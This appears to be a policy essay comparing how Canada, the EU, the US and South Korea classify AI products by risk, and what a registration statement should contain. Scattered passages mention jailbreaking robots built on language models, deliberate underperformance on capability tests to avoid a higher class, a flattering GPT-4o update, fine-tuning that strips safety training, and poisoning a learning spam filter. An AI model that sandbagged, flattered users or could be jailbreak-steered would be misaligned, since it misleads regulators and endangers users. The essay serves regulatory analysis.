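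### Points in Canada

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a department to complete it before using an automated system to make, or help make, an administrative decision about a client. The directive binds departments as users and has no effect on sales between private parties, but a legislator could apply the same method to providers.

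The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions cover, among other things, how long the effects of a decision last, whether anyone can reverse them, whether the people affected are vulnerable, and whether the algorithm is hard to explain. Each answer earns points, and the raw impact score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. The mitigation questions cover matters such as consultation, data quality checks and ways to appeal. A department that collects at least 80% of the mitigation points has 15% deducted from its raw score, and a department below 80% gets no deduction.

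| Level | Score | Expected effect of the decisions | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | The system may |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | The system may |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting, hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent | A person |

A system with a raw score of 56% is in Level III. With enough mitigation points, its score falls to 47.6% (0.85 × 56%), which is Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The deduction can't move a system down more than one level, and a system with a raw score above about 88% stays in Level IV regardless of mitigation.

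A points system can place a product that nobody thought to list, and anyone can see how it got its result. Unlike a list, though, it adds up points, so a product with one severe risk can score lower than a product with many mild ones. A system that handles little personal data, is easy to explain and could occasionally kill someone might score lower than a complicated system for parking permits. The deduction has a similar problem, because consulting widely and keeping good documents lower the score even where they don't make the decision any less dangerous. A designer could fix this by letting certain answers, such as a risk of death, set a minimum level regardless of the total.

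### Definitions of impact in an American bill and a Korean law

In November 2023 a group of US senators led by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. A Senate committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it. The bill had two categories. A "high-impact" system was one its developer built specifically to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care or insurance. A "critical-impact" system made decisions with the same kind of effect in criminal justice, in running critical infrastructure, or in collecting biometric data without consent.

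Firms that deployed high-impact systems would have had to file a report with the Commerce Department before deployment and every year afterwards. Critical-impact systems would have needed a risk assessment at least 30 days before release, and their makers would have had to certify that the systems met federal standards.

To fall into either category, a system had to be on the list and also pose a significant risk to constitutional rights or safety. The bill defined "significant risk" as a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability and long-duration harm. Taken literally, that definition excludes many products, such as one that kills one user in a million, because the harm is severe and permanent but not highly probable.

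South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also combines a list with a harm test, but its harm test is looser. "High-impact AI" is AI used in a listed area that may significantly affect, or endanger, people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, hiring, lending, transport and the assessment of school pupils, and the government can add others by decree. Firms must check beforehand whether their product qualifies, and can ask the science ministry for confirmation if they are unsure. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least a year.

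### Two products, five answers

Unlike the patient chatbot, the spam filter gets the same treatment everywhere. It isn't a medical device, makes no decisions about a government's clients, and has none of the uses on the European, American or Korean lists.

| Scheme | Spam filter | Patient chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No category-specific duties | High-risk if it is a medical device of class IIa or above, or an emergency triage system; otherwise a duty to disclose that it is a machine |
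| FDA | Not a device | Possibly no enforcement; otherwise De Novo review or Class III approval |
| Canada | Outside the directive | Outside if it only advises; scored if it decides who gets care |
| Thune-Klobuchar bill | Neither category | High-impact only if it decides access to care; never critical-impact |
| South Korea | Not high-impact | Probably high-impact |

In the EU, the chatbot's class under the AI Act depends on its class under medical device law. That law puts software in at least class IIa if it provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death. According to a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, official guidance treats AI devices of class IIa and above as high-risk because a notified body has to assess them, but doesn't treat ordinary class I software that way.

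The chatbot could also qualify as high-risk under Annex III, which includes emergency triage. According to Osborne Clarke, another law firm, the Commission's draft names software that prioritises patients in an emergency department, and a chatbot that assesses the urgency of a mental health crisis could also be covered, but tools for managing appointments are not. A chatbot that is high-risk only as a medical device has until August 2028 to comply, while one that also does emergency triage has until December 2027. The self-granted exemption would be of little use, since it applies only to Annex III and the chatbot evaluates people's health and gives specific recommendations.

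The American answer is harder to predict. The FDA's policy is not to enforce device rules against certain low-risk software, including questionnaires that ask about symptoms and suggest a suitable type of health care facility. The chatbot's provider could argue that its product does just that. But a chatbot that answers in free text, and can tell a man with chest pain to go to bed, goes well beyond a fixed questionnaire. If the FDA treats it as a device, there is no authorised language-model device to compare it with, so the provider faces De Novo review or full approval. The same chatbot could therefore get no review or the most demanding one the agency has, depending on how the agency describes it.

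Canada's directive and the Thune-Klobuchar bill distinguish advice from decisions. A chatbot that recommends staying at home may count as advice, because the patient can still go to hospital. If a clinic lets the chatbot choose who gets an appointment, the chatbot is deciding access to care. But people use triage tools because they don't trust their own judgment, so a frightened patient may treat the advice as a decision. A scheme that puts advice in a lower category therefore underestimates the harm that bad advice can do.

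The bill's upper category would also not necessarily have contained the deadliest products. It covered biometric identification and criminal justice, while the chatbot could be at most "high-impact" even if it sent hundreds of heart-attack patients home. The bill sorted products partly by their threat to civil liberties, which is a reasonable concern, but it means that the two categories don't form a single scale from less harm to more.

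### Harms that lists miss

A list of uses can miss products its drafters didn't have in mind. An app that plays the part of a friend or romantic partner may have lonely teenagers among its users, and it can encourage dependence or respond badly to someone who talks of suicide. Annex III doesn't list companionship. Unless the app falls under another entry, or manipulates people so badly that it counts as a banned practice, its provider mainly has to disclose that the companion is a machine.

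Regulators can amend lists, but not always quickly or freely. The European Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it, but only within the eight existing areas. Annex I is harder to change. According to the Commission, products can join it only if legislators widen one of the listed product laws or add another law. The new bans on sexual imagery give some idea of how long changes can take. The abuse was widely known and had few defenders, but legislators adopted the bans in July 2026. They take effect that December, 28 months after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

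An open definition of harm would close many of these gaps but create uncertainty. Lists also leave some uncertainty. In 2023 the appliedAI Institute, a German research centre, tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It found 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, and couldn't classify the remaining 40%. The Commission's guidelines should reduce that share, but they are still drafts, and even the final version won't bind the courts.

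The FDA's default of starting new kinds of device in the highest class handles new products better than a longer or vaguer list would, but it works because it applies only to medical devices. If every new kind of software started in the highest class, the review queue would fill with low-risk products such as games and calendars. A legislator could use the same default only in areas where mistakes are known to be dangerous, so that a new kind of health or transport product would start in a high class and a new kind of game in a low one.

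### Harms spread over many people

Most schemes classify a product by the harm it could do to one person, such as death, a lost job or a refused loan, and give much less weight to how many people use it. If the patient chatbot misjudges one heart attack in 200, a clinic with 40 such cases a year will have one mistake every five years, while a national health service with 20,000 cases a year will have 100 mistakes annually. Device law puts the chatbot in the same class in both settings.

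Small losses get even less attention. Suppose ten million office workers use the spam filter, and each loses one wanted message a year at an average cost of $5. The losses total $50m a year, but nobody would sue over them. If better testing could prevent them, then by the previous section's calculation it would be worth as much as preventing a 5% chance of a $1bn disaster, enough to justify a signed declaration based on a standard set of tests. Yet every scheme leaves the filter unregulated, which is right for a small company that sells it to a few hundred offices.

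Lists can cover harm spread thinly across many people if drafters recognise it in advance. For example, the European, American and Korean lists all include employment, even though an applicant whom hiring software ranks slightly too low may never notice, and the damage shows only in figures for thousands of applicants.

The EU also has a category based on size. Under its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks they create for society and submit to audits. The EU's Omnibus gives the Commission supervision of AI systems that qualify as such a platform or are built into one, and makes those risk assessments and audits the starting point for checking them. This catches harms that look trivial for any one user, but it covers only the very largest firms and applies only after launch. A certification scheme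 could use the number of users more simply by moving a product up a category when it passes a set number. The provider would then have to seek a certificate while its product was already on sale, which is awkward but no worse than what a growing company faces when it passes the threshold for publishing audited accounts.

### Describing a product into a lower class

In all these schemes, the category depends at least partly on what the firm says its product is for. A firm that wants to avoid a costly review can change either the product or just its description. It might relabel the patient chatbot a "wellness companion" that offers "general health information", even though the model is the same and the same people still ask it about chest pain.

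The European Commission's draft tries to prevent this by judging intended purpose from the provider's instructions, contracts, advertising and technical documents together. A line in the terms of service that excludes medical use wouldn't help a provider whose advertisement shows someone asking the system about chest pain. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, those uses would count as part of its purpose. This rule matters most for assistants built on general-purpose models, which are hard to classify because they have no single use.

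New York City offers some evidence of what happens when firms decide for themselves whether a rule applies. Since July 2023, it has required employers who use automated hiring tools to publish an annual bias audit, but only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide whether it does. When Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues checked 391 employers, they found 18 published audits. Some of the others may not use such tools, so this doesn't prove that they were dodging the rule. But outsiders can't tell which firms are following it, and the European database will have the same problem now that it no longer includes firms' reasons.

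Fines have little effect on small firms. Under the AI Act, a provider that skips the high-risk duties risks a fine of up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever is lower, and the Omnibus extended this concession to somewhat larger companies. If the high-risk class would cost a provider €3m, and the provider has a turnover of €100m and qualifies for the concession, its fine can't exceed €3m. The fine would then cancel the saving only if the firm were certain to be caught and fined the maximum. A firm with a turnover of €10bn could be fined €300m, so a 1% chance of that fine would cancel the same saving. The authority can also take the product off the market and victims can sue, but the firms with the strongest reason to under-classify still have the least to lose.

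Two cheap measures would help. The first is to let firms ask the ministry beforehand, as Korea does. This protects honest firms that aren't sure, but it does nothing about firms that would rather not know. The second would address those firms by having the authority review the reasoning behind a random sample of self-exempted products each year. If it checked one in ten and moved misclassified products into the right class at the provider's expense, it would also learn which exemptions firms abuse most, which the database can no longer show.

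## General-purpose models, which have no single use to classify

A general-purpose model has no main use, unlike the chatbot relabelled as a wellness companion. Suppose a toy company puts the third example product, the model sold through an interface, into a talking bear, a school publisher builds a maths tutor on it, and the patient chatbot's provider uses it to run a triage line. Under the EU's tiers by use, the triage line is high-risk, the tutor is high-risk if it grades pupils, and the bear is high-risk if toy law requires an outside body to assess it. A regulator could classify the model by its most dangerous use, but that would put almost every general-purpose model in the top category, because some users will ask it about medical symptoms such as chest pain.

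The AI Act originally covered only systems with a specific purpose, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

### The model's maker or the product's seller

If only the sellers file, three firms must each test a model that they didn't build and can't inspect. A flaw in the model also reaches every product built on it. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes research showing that robots built on language models inherit the models' weakness to jailbreaking, the use of specially worded requests to get round safeguards. An attacker could jailbreak a robot to make it run into people, and fixing one robot would leave the others exposed.

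If only the model's maker files, nobody reports what the sellers added. The maker may not know whether the toy company lets a small child talk to the bear alone, or what instructions the triage firm gives the model for treating a worried caller.

American legislators have mostly placed duties on model developers. New York's RAISE Act and California's Senate Bill 53 apply only to them, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would also have covered auditors and firms that sell computing power, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. All this legislation needs a way to identify dangerous models without referring to a use. Drafters have tried using the amount of computation in training, the abilities shown in tests, and the developer's size.

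### Training computation

Training a model takes a countable number of arithmetic operations, so a regulator can base a rule on that number. Developers plan the number in advance, which lets the regulator apply the rule before the model exists. More computation has also generally produced more capable models. The rule leaves out nearly all small firms and universities, which can't afford the largest training runs.

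Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). The provider of a model that poses systemic risk must test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

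When it notifies the Commission, the provider can rebut the presumption by showing that, because of its particular characteristics, the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. For example, a firm whose expensive training run produced a mediocre model could submit the poor test results. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on evidence such as benchmark scores and the number of business users. The threshold therefore determines who has the burden of proof, but the legal test is still the model's capability.

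DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, shows that training computation can be a misleading guide to a model's capability. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the parameters active for each token (a word or piece of a word), times the number of tokens in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold and a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in most American proposals. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests the model roughly matched GPT-4o, one of the leading models of the time. Outside estimates put the older, weaker original GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold.

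*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) predicts more cases like this as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, roughly the pace researchers have estimated for recent language models. An ability that took 10^26 operations in mid-2026 would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 in mid-2028, and a rule fixed at 10^26 would miss it. Distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's output, has a similar effect. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, covered some distilled models for this reason, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

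A rule based on computation also can't distinguish between large models with different capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes as having unprecedented cyber capabilities. The rule would put Mythos in the same class as any other model of its size, including one that is bad at hacking.

### Measured capability

A hacking test would single out Mythos. A rule based on test results measures danger much more directly than one based on training computation, and it would cover an efficient model such as DeepSeek-V3 however little computation was used to train it.

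But test results are available only after some training, and they cover only what somebody thought to test. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, can't answer law exam questions or write computer programs, so a set of general benchmarks would put it in the lowest class. Its developers nevertheless left viral sequences out of the training data for the published version, as a precaution against misuse. Classifying ESM3 correctly would require a biology test written for protein-design models.

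Fixed pass marks also go out of date, but they come to cover too many models, whereas fixed computation thresholds come to cover too few. Cheap models in 2026 routinely pass exam-style benchmarks that only the leading models passed a few years ago, so an old pass mark would now put many ordinary models in the top class. A developer can also train its model to do badly on the test to get a lower class. A capability rule therefore needs a body that keeps writing new tests and keeps some of them secret.

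### The developer's size

Safety testing costs money, and revenue is easy to check because firms already report it to tax authorities and investors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has sponsored two of the bills discussed below, says his approach puts oversight on the largest developers and the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*.

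Revenue measures past sales, but a new firm can spend a great deal before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3bn within a year without a product on the market. If the company trained a model as capable as Mythos, a revenue rule would put that model in the same class as a student project. The rule would also put a supermarket chain's small program for writing product descriptions in the top class, because of the chain's revenue.

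Legislators usually combine a computation threshold with a financial one. California's law covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and it adds duties for those with yearly revenue above $500m. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a bill that would have covered a model only if its training exceeded 10^26 operations and cost at least $100m in computing. The cost condition would have weakened the rule as computing became cheaper. If the price halved, a developer could do twice as much training before reaching $100m. A state agency could have changed the computation figure after 2027, but not the dollar amount.

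### The Center for AI Policy's four levels

In April 2024 a Washington advocacy group published a complete bill that relied mainly on computation and capability, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) offered it to congressional offices as a text to borrow from. It would have created a new federal agency and four levels of concern:

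| Level | Which models | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Initially, those under 10^24 operations | Nothing |
| Medium | 10^24 operations or more, with a small chance of a dangerous capability | Register the training plan, test monthly, and stop and report if the model scores 80% on any listed benchmark |
| High | At least one capability that could pose a major security risk, or capabilities at or near the frontier | Obtain permits |
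| Extremely high | The agency would define these within 12 months | Meet special conditions, which the agency would write within 30 months |

At the high level, a developer would need separate permits for its hardware, training, possession of the model's parameters, and deployment. A substantial change to the model or its users would require a new application. Three randomly chosen officials would score each application on matters such as protection against theft and the developer's ability to forecast its model's capabilities. They would have 60 days, and the developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Developers of specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages.

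Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill "abjectly unconstitutional" because it would require permission in advance. Matt Mittelsteadt objected to a clause requiring courts that struck down part of the Act to rewrite that part to reduce security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. He took this to mean that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply.

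In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the bill clause by clause. He supported most of its aims and defended the clause on the courts, but found faults in the drafting. A training permit would cover only the features the developer had declared, and he couldn't tell what counted as a feature. The short form was open to image generators, which he thought could be dangerous. He also wanted firm requirements instead of scores, because a developer could spend heavily on a model without knowing what would earn a permit. The panel could take the applicant's reputation into account, and he feared officials might use this to favour insiders.

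The score is the most serious of these faults. A permit system is tolerable if a careful developer can predict the decision, but the bill left nearly all the criteria to an agency that didn't exist yet. Green-Lowe, the Center's director, defended the bill in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* as a set of narrowly targeted rules backed by emergency powers. The 10^24 threshold doesn't look narrow, and Mowshowitz thought it was too low, though it would have covered DeepSeek-V3.

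### The FRONTIER Act and the draft before it

In July 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, counting any fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) by the developer. The bill sorts the developers of these models into classes by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years, and each class also has the duties of the class below it.

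| Class | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new model |
| Large | Over $50m | At least $1bn | Publish a safety framework, register yearly, hire an outside auditor |
| Very large | Over $5bn | At least $10bn | Undergo regular assessment by a licensed verifier |

The bill deals only with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given help that isn't publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; escaped human control; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if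 a person did it. Developers must reduce the risk until the model's expected benefits outweigh it.

Under this definition, the heart attacks that the patient chatbot misses don't count, even if it misses 100 a year across a national health service. They happen one at a time, and bad medical advice isn't on the list of acts. The FRONTIER Act covers disasters, so a scheme for certifying products would still need rules for everyday harm.

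Obernolte and Trahan had released a broader discussion draft in June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It used the same 10^26 line and the same casualty and damage figures, but didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. It also left cyber weapons out of its list of weapons, though it covered cyberattacks by the model itself. The biggest difference is in who counts as a developer. The June draft covered only firms with more than $50m in revenue in the previous year, and classed those above $500m as large. It would not have covered a firm with $20m a year in revenue and $2bn of AI spending over three years, which is a large developer under the July bill. A firm with no revenue, such as Safe Superintelligence in its first year, would still have only the basic duties.

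The July bill requires officials to review its thresholds every two years and take gains in efficiency into account. But they may only raise the thresholds, whereas the European Commission can move its line in either direction. This is a weakness in the bill, because if dangerous abilities come to need less computation to train, the right response may be to lower the 10^26 line, and that would take another act of Congress. The Center for AI Policy's bill had the opposite bias. It required officials to correct thresholds that were inadequate, and Mowshowitz complained that it didn't require them to relax thresholds that had become unnecessary.

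Both House texts would also override some state laws. The June draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. Bullock considered the draft the best federal proposal on frontier safety so far, but thought this provision made it do more harm than good. The July bill would bar new state duties on developers only for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but with no end date. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the new version but objected to its limits on states and its lack of a channel for whistleblowers.

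Neither text had become law by December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the June draft was split into 11 bills, and that by September most of its contents had cleared the House Science Committee but had not reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

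### The third product under each rule

Suppose the provider of the third example product trained it with 4 × 10^25 operations, earns $300m a year and has spent $700m on AI over three years. The provider later trains the product further, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

| Rule | At 4 × 10^25 | At 1.1 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed systemic risk | Presumed systemic risk |
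| Center for AI Policy bill | Medium concern, or high if it scores 80% on a listed benchmark or is near the frontier | The same tests, with high concern more likely |
| California's SB 53 | Not covered | Covered, but the developer isn't "large" |
| June 2026 draft | Not covered | Covered, but the developer isn't "large" |
| FRONTIER Act | Not covered | Covered, but the developer isn't "large" |
| Revenue above $500m alone | Not covered | Not covered |

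The class would be the same if the model ran only in talking bears or only on triage lines. That is reasonable for dangers present in every use, such as help with a cyberattack, but it means none of these rules can replace the check on the triage line. LawAI made a related point to a Californian working group on AI, arguing that different AI risks call for different tests of who is covered.

### One registration, many short statements

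The obvious solution is to divide registration between the model's maker and the sellers of products built on it. The maker registers the model once, describing its training, its general abilities and the dangers common to all uses. The seller of each high-harm product files a shorter statement that cites the model's registration and describes what the seller changed and how the finished product performed. Products outside the high-harm category might need no statement.

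This would save a lot of repeated work. If testing a model costs $2m, testing a product costs $200,000 and 500 high-harm products use the same model, full statements for all of them would cost $1.1bn, compared with $102m for one registration and 500 short statements. American drug law already has a similar arrangement, in which an ingredient supplier can give the FDA a confidential master file and drug makers can refer to it in their applications without seeing the recipe. EU law requires the maker of a general-purpose model to give technical information to firms that build on it, but the provider of a high-risk system remains responsible for the conformity assessment.

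The main objection is that both files can be accurate and still miss a harm. Suppose the model tends to agree with users, and the triage firm instructs it to be reassuring. A man writes that his chest hurts but it's probably indigestion, and the chatbot agrees. The maker tested the model without those instructions, and the seller tested the chatbot with patients who listed their symptoms without guessing at the cause.

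The gap widens when the seller modifies the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a model provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For the third example product, that is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than a triage firm would use. But Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that training on ten examples could undo much of the safety training in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. After such a change, the registration could describe safeguards that the product no longer has.

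Incidents can go unreported in the same way. The AI Act requires providers of both systems and the riskiest models to report serious incidents, but LawAI points out that it defines "serious incident" only for systems. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's maker wouldn't have to report a safeguard that failed one patient at a time. The bill would also appear to stop states from requiring developers to file such reports, though a state could still ask the clinic for them.

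The seller should therefore have to test the finished product, with its own instructions and any fine-tuning, and be liable to customers for all of it. It can do this only if the law requires the maker to share the relevant test results and warn sellers about newly discovered faults, because a small triage firm has no bargaining power over a large AI company. The seller may also be unable to pay damages for a death. Joint and several liability for AI developers, as in the Center for AI Policy's bill, would let the widow recover from the maker as well. Some makers would respond by banning medical uses in their contracts, and a court would then have to decide whether the ban was genuine or whether the maker knew about the triage lines and kept charging their operators.

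## What the registration statement must contain

Each item in a registration statement should be able to change a decision about the product. An examiner can't act on the claim that a chatbot uses advanced machine learning, but if the firm discloses that it trained the chatbot on answers that patients rated highly, the examiner can ask whether the chatbot reassures people who need emergency care.

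Two existing lists include much of what a registration statement must contain. The European Commission's *Annex IV* sets out the technical documentation that providers of high-risk systems must prepare under the AI Act. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national register that developers of the most capable models would have to join before release.

### The product, its uses and its category

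The authority needs the provider's name to know whom to contact and the version number to match the tests to the product on sale. Without a version number, a firm could test a large, expensive model and then sell a cheaper one under the same name. Annex IV also requires the provider to explain how the version relates to earlier ones and to list every form in which it sells the system, such as a download or an interface for other software. For a stronger check, the firm could file a cryptographic fingerprint of the parameters, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single number. A seller that rents its model from another company would need that company to supply the code.

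The list of uses determines which tests make sense. It should include uses the firm doesn't want but can expect, because parents will ask the patient chatbot about their babies even if the instructions tell them not to. The examiner can then require a test of its answers about infants or a safeguard that blocks such questions. For a general-purpose model, McKernon and colleagues would ask only for a few plain sentences on its purpose, plus any major alternative uses the developer came across.

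The firm should have to give reasons for the harm category it claims, because that category determines how closely anyone reviews the rest of the statement. Annex IV of the EU AI Act doesn't ask for these reasons, since only providers who accept that their systems are high-risk prepare the technical documentation it covers. The reasons matter most for products in the lower categories. For example, a firm that calls its triage chatbot low-risk could explain why in three sentences, and an examiner could reject that explanation in a few minutes.

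### Training data and compute

A model tends to do worst on cases that were rare in its training data. Women having heart attacks are somewhat more likely than men to have symptoms other than chest pain, so a triage chatbot trained mostly on men's records may miss more women. Annex IV requires a general description of the data sets, their origin, and how the firm selected, labelled and cleaned them. It also requires the firm to state the system's accuracy for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used. An examiner with this information could spot the gap and ask for separate results for women.

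McKernon and colleagues would require much less. Developers would report the amount of data to within 5% and tick its types on a list that includes genetic and chemical toxicity data. They would not have to name their sources at first, because firms treat their data as a trade secret and fear copyright lawsuits, and McKernon and colleagues expect that a stricter rule would delay the register. An official could tell from the checklist that a model has learned from toxicity data and needs a chemistry test, but not that most of the patients in the data were men.

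The amount of training computation shows whether a model crosses a legal threshold. McKernon and colleagues want developers to report this figure to within 10%, counting later rounds of training. They also want developers to report the total capacity of the computers they used, but not the location, which could help a saboteur. An official can use the two figures to check how long a developer says training took. If a firm reports 4 × 10^25 operations on machines that perform 10^19 a second, training must have taken at least 46 days, so a claim of three weeks must be wrong.

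### The learning algorithm and the finished model

A learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts a model from data. The spam filter is simple enough to show its algorithm in full. Suppose the filter looks only for the word "invoice" and gives it a weight, *w*. It estimates the chance that a message containing the word is junk as 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)), and sends anything above 50% to the junk folder. With a weight of 0.4, the estimate is about 60%, so these messages go to junk.

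When a user corrects the filter, this rule changes the weight:

new weight = old weight + 0.5 × (correct answer − estimate)

The correct answer is 1 for junk and 0 for a wanted message. A user who moves an invoice back to the inbox therefore lowers the weight from 0.4 to 0.10 (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.60), and the estimate falls to 53%. If a second user does the same, the weight falls to −0.16 and the estimate to 46%, so invoices reach the inbox.

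The learning algorithm is the rule that changes the weight. The architecture is the formula for the estimate, and the model is that formula together with the current weight. Two offices can buy the same filter and have different models a week later because their staff corrected different messages.

A large language model has billions of weights, but the basic step is similar. The model makes a prediction, and the algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Developers usually do this in stages, each with a different standard for a good result. The model first learns to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, then to imitate example answers, and then to produce answers that earn a high score from people or another program.

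European law already requires some of this information. Annex IV covers the training methods, the general logic of the algorithms and what the system is designed to optimise. Makers of general-purpose models must document much the same information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. McKernon and colleagues would ask for the type of architecture and the number of layers, without enough detail for a rival to copy the model. Their list does not include the training method.

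### Products that go on learning

The provider can test the spam filter on the day it files the statement, but two clicks by the customer then change the filter. Someone who sends fraudulent invoices could exploit this by getting into two accounts at an office and marking the invoices as wanted. If the update rule multiplied each correction by 0.01 instead of 0.5, the attack would take about 73 corrections. An examiner who has the rule can calculate this before the sale, but a test of the original filter would not reveal it.

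The EU's definition of an AI system, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces on its *Annex IV* page, includes systems that adapt after deployment. Annex IV requires providers to describe in detail any changes they have planned in advance. For a product that learns from its customers, the description should cover which data change the model, how much one user can change it, whether the provider tests new weights before they take effect, and whether it can restore the old ones.

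Most chat assistants don't learn in this way. Their weights stay fixed until the provider releases a new version, which it can test first. A fixed model can still seem to learn if the product keeps notes on each user or looks things up in documents that change. The statement should cover these notes and documents too, since the chatbot's advice could get worse if a clinic uploads an out-of-date guideline.

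### What a description can and cannot show

The most useful part of the description is what the training rewarded. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in standard tests and user trials, but no test before release measured flattery specifically. An examiner who knew about the new reward would have had good reason to ask for a test of flattery.

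The description also helps an examiner judge whether a test score is meaningful. If the firm tested the patient chatbot on the same written cases used to train it, a high score may show only that the chatbot memorized those cases.

The description of training isn't enough to predict how the finished model will behave. In 2020 Tom McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT, a Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The description would have been the same for every copy, because they used the same data and algorithm and only random choices during training differed. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on one simple type of question outside that test, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

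New abilities are also hard to foresee. *Certified Safe* cites research in which abilities such as solving difficult mathematics problems appeared suddenly as models grew. Some researchers think these jumps come partly from the scoring, because steady improvement looks sudden when a test gives no credit for nearly right answers. Still, a regulator would struggle to say in advance which tasks a larger model will manage. *Certified Safe* proposes that developers estimate, before they get permission to train a model, how its capabilities will progress, and that those capabilities be measured at points during training. Badly wrong estimates would show the regulator that the firm doesn't understand its own model.

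The source code has the same limits. Scherer proposed voluntary certificates that would limit a firm's liability. Applicants would hand over the complete source code, a description of the test environments, the system's performance in them, and anything else relevant to safety. An official can learn a great deal from hand-written code. But in machine learning, as Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI*, people specify only the framework, and the system learns the rest from data. An official who read the spam filter's code would find the formula and the rule but not the weight that determines where the invoices go.

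### The case for asking only for test results

If the description of a system's training doesn't predict its behaviour, legislators could leave it out and ask only for test results. Bad advice harms patients whatever training produced it. The FDA approves drugs that nobody fully understands, and people took paracetamol for decades while scientists argued about how it works. A description also costs money to write and may give away trade secrets, and a lazy examiner might check the paperwork instead of the product. A rule that named particular training methods would soon be out of date.

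These are good reasons not to demand source code, but weaker reasons not to require a short description. Even drug law doesn't rely on results alone, and an application to the FDA must explain how the company makes the drug, because a trial of one batch is poor evidence about pills made in another way. Likewise, a test of a filter is poor evidence about the filter after it has changed. A description also gives an examiner grounds to ask for a test the firm hadn't planned, such as one for flattery.

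For a fixed product, half a page would be enough to state what each stage of training rewarded, where the data came from and whether the data could have included any test cases. A product that keeps learning needs a longer description, including the update rule and its limits. If the firm can't provide one, it should sell a fixed version.

### Tests, expected harm and life after sale

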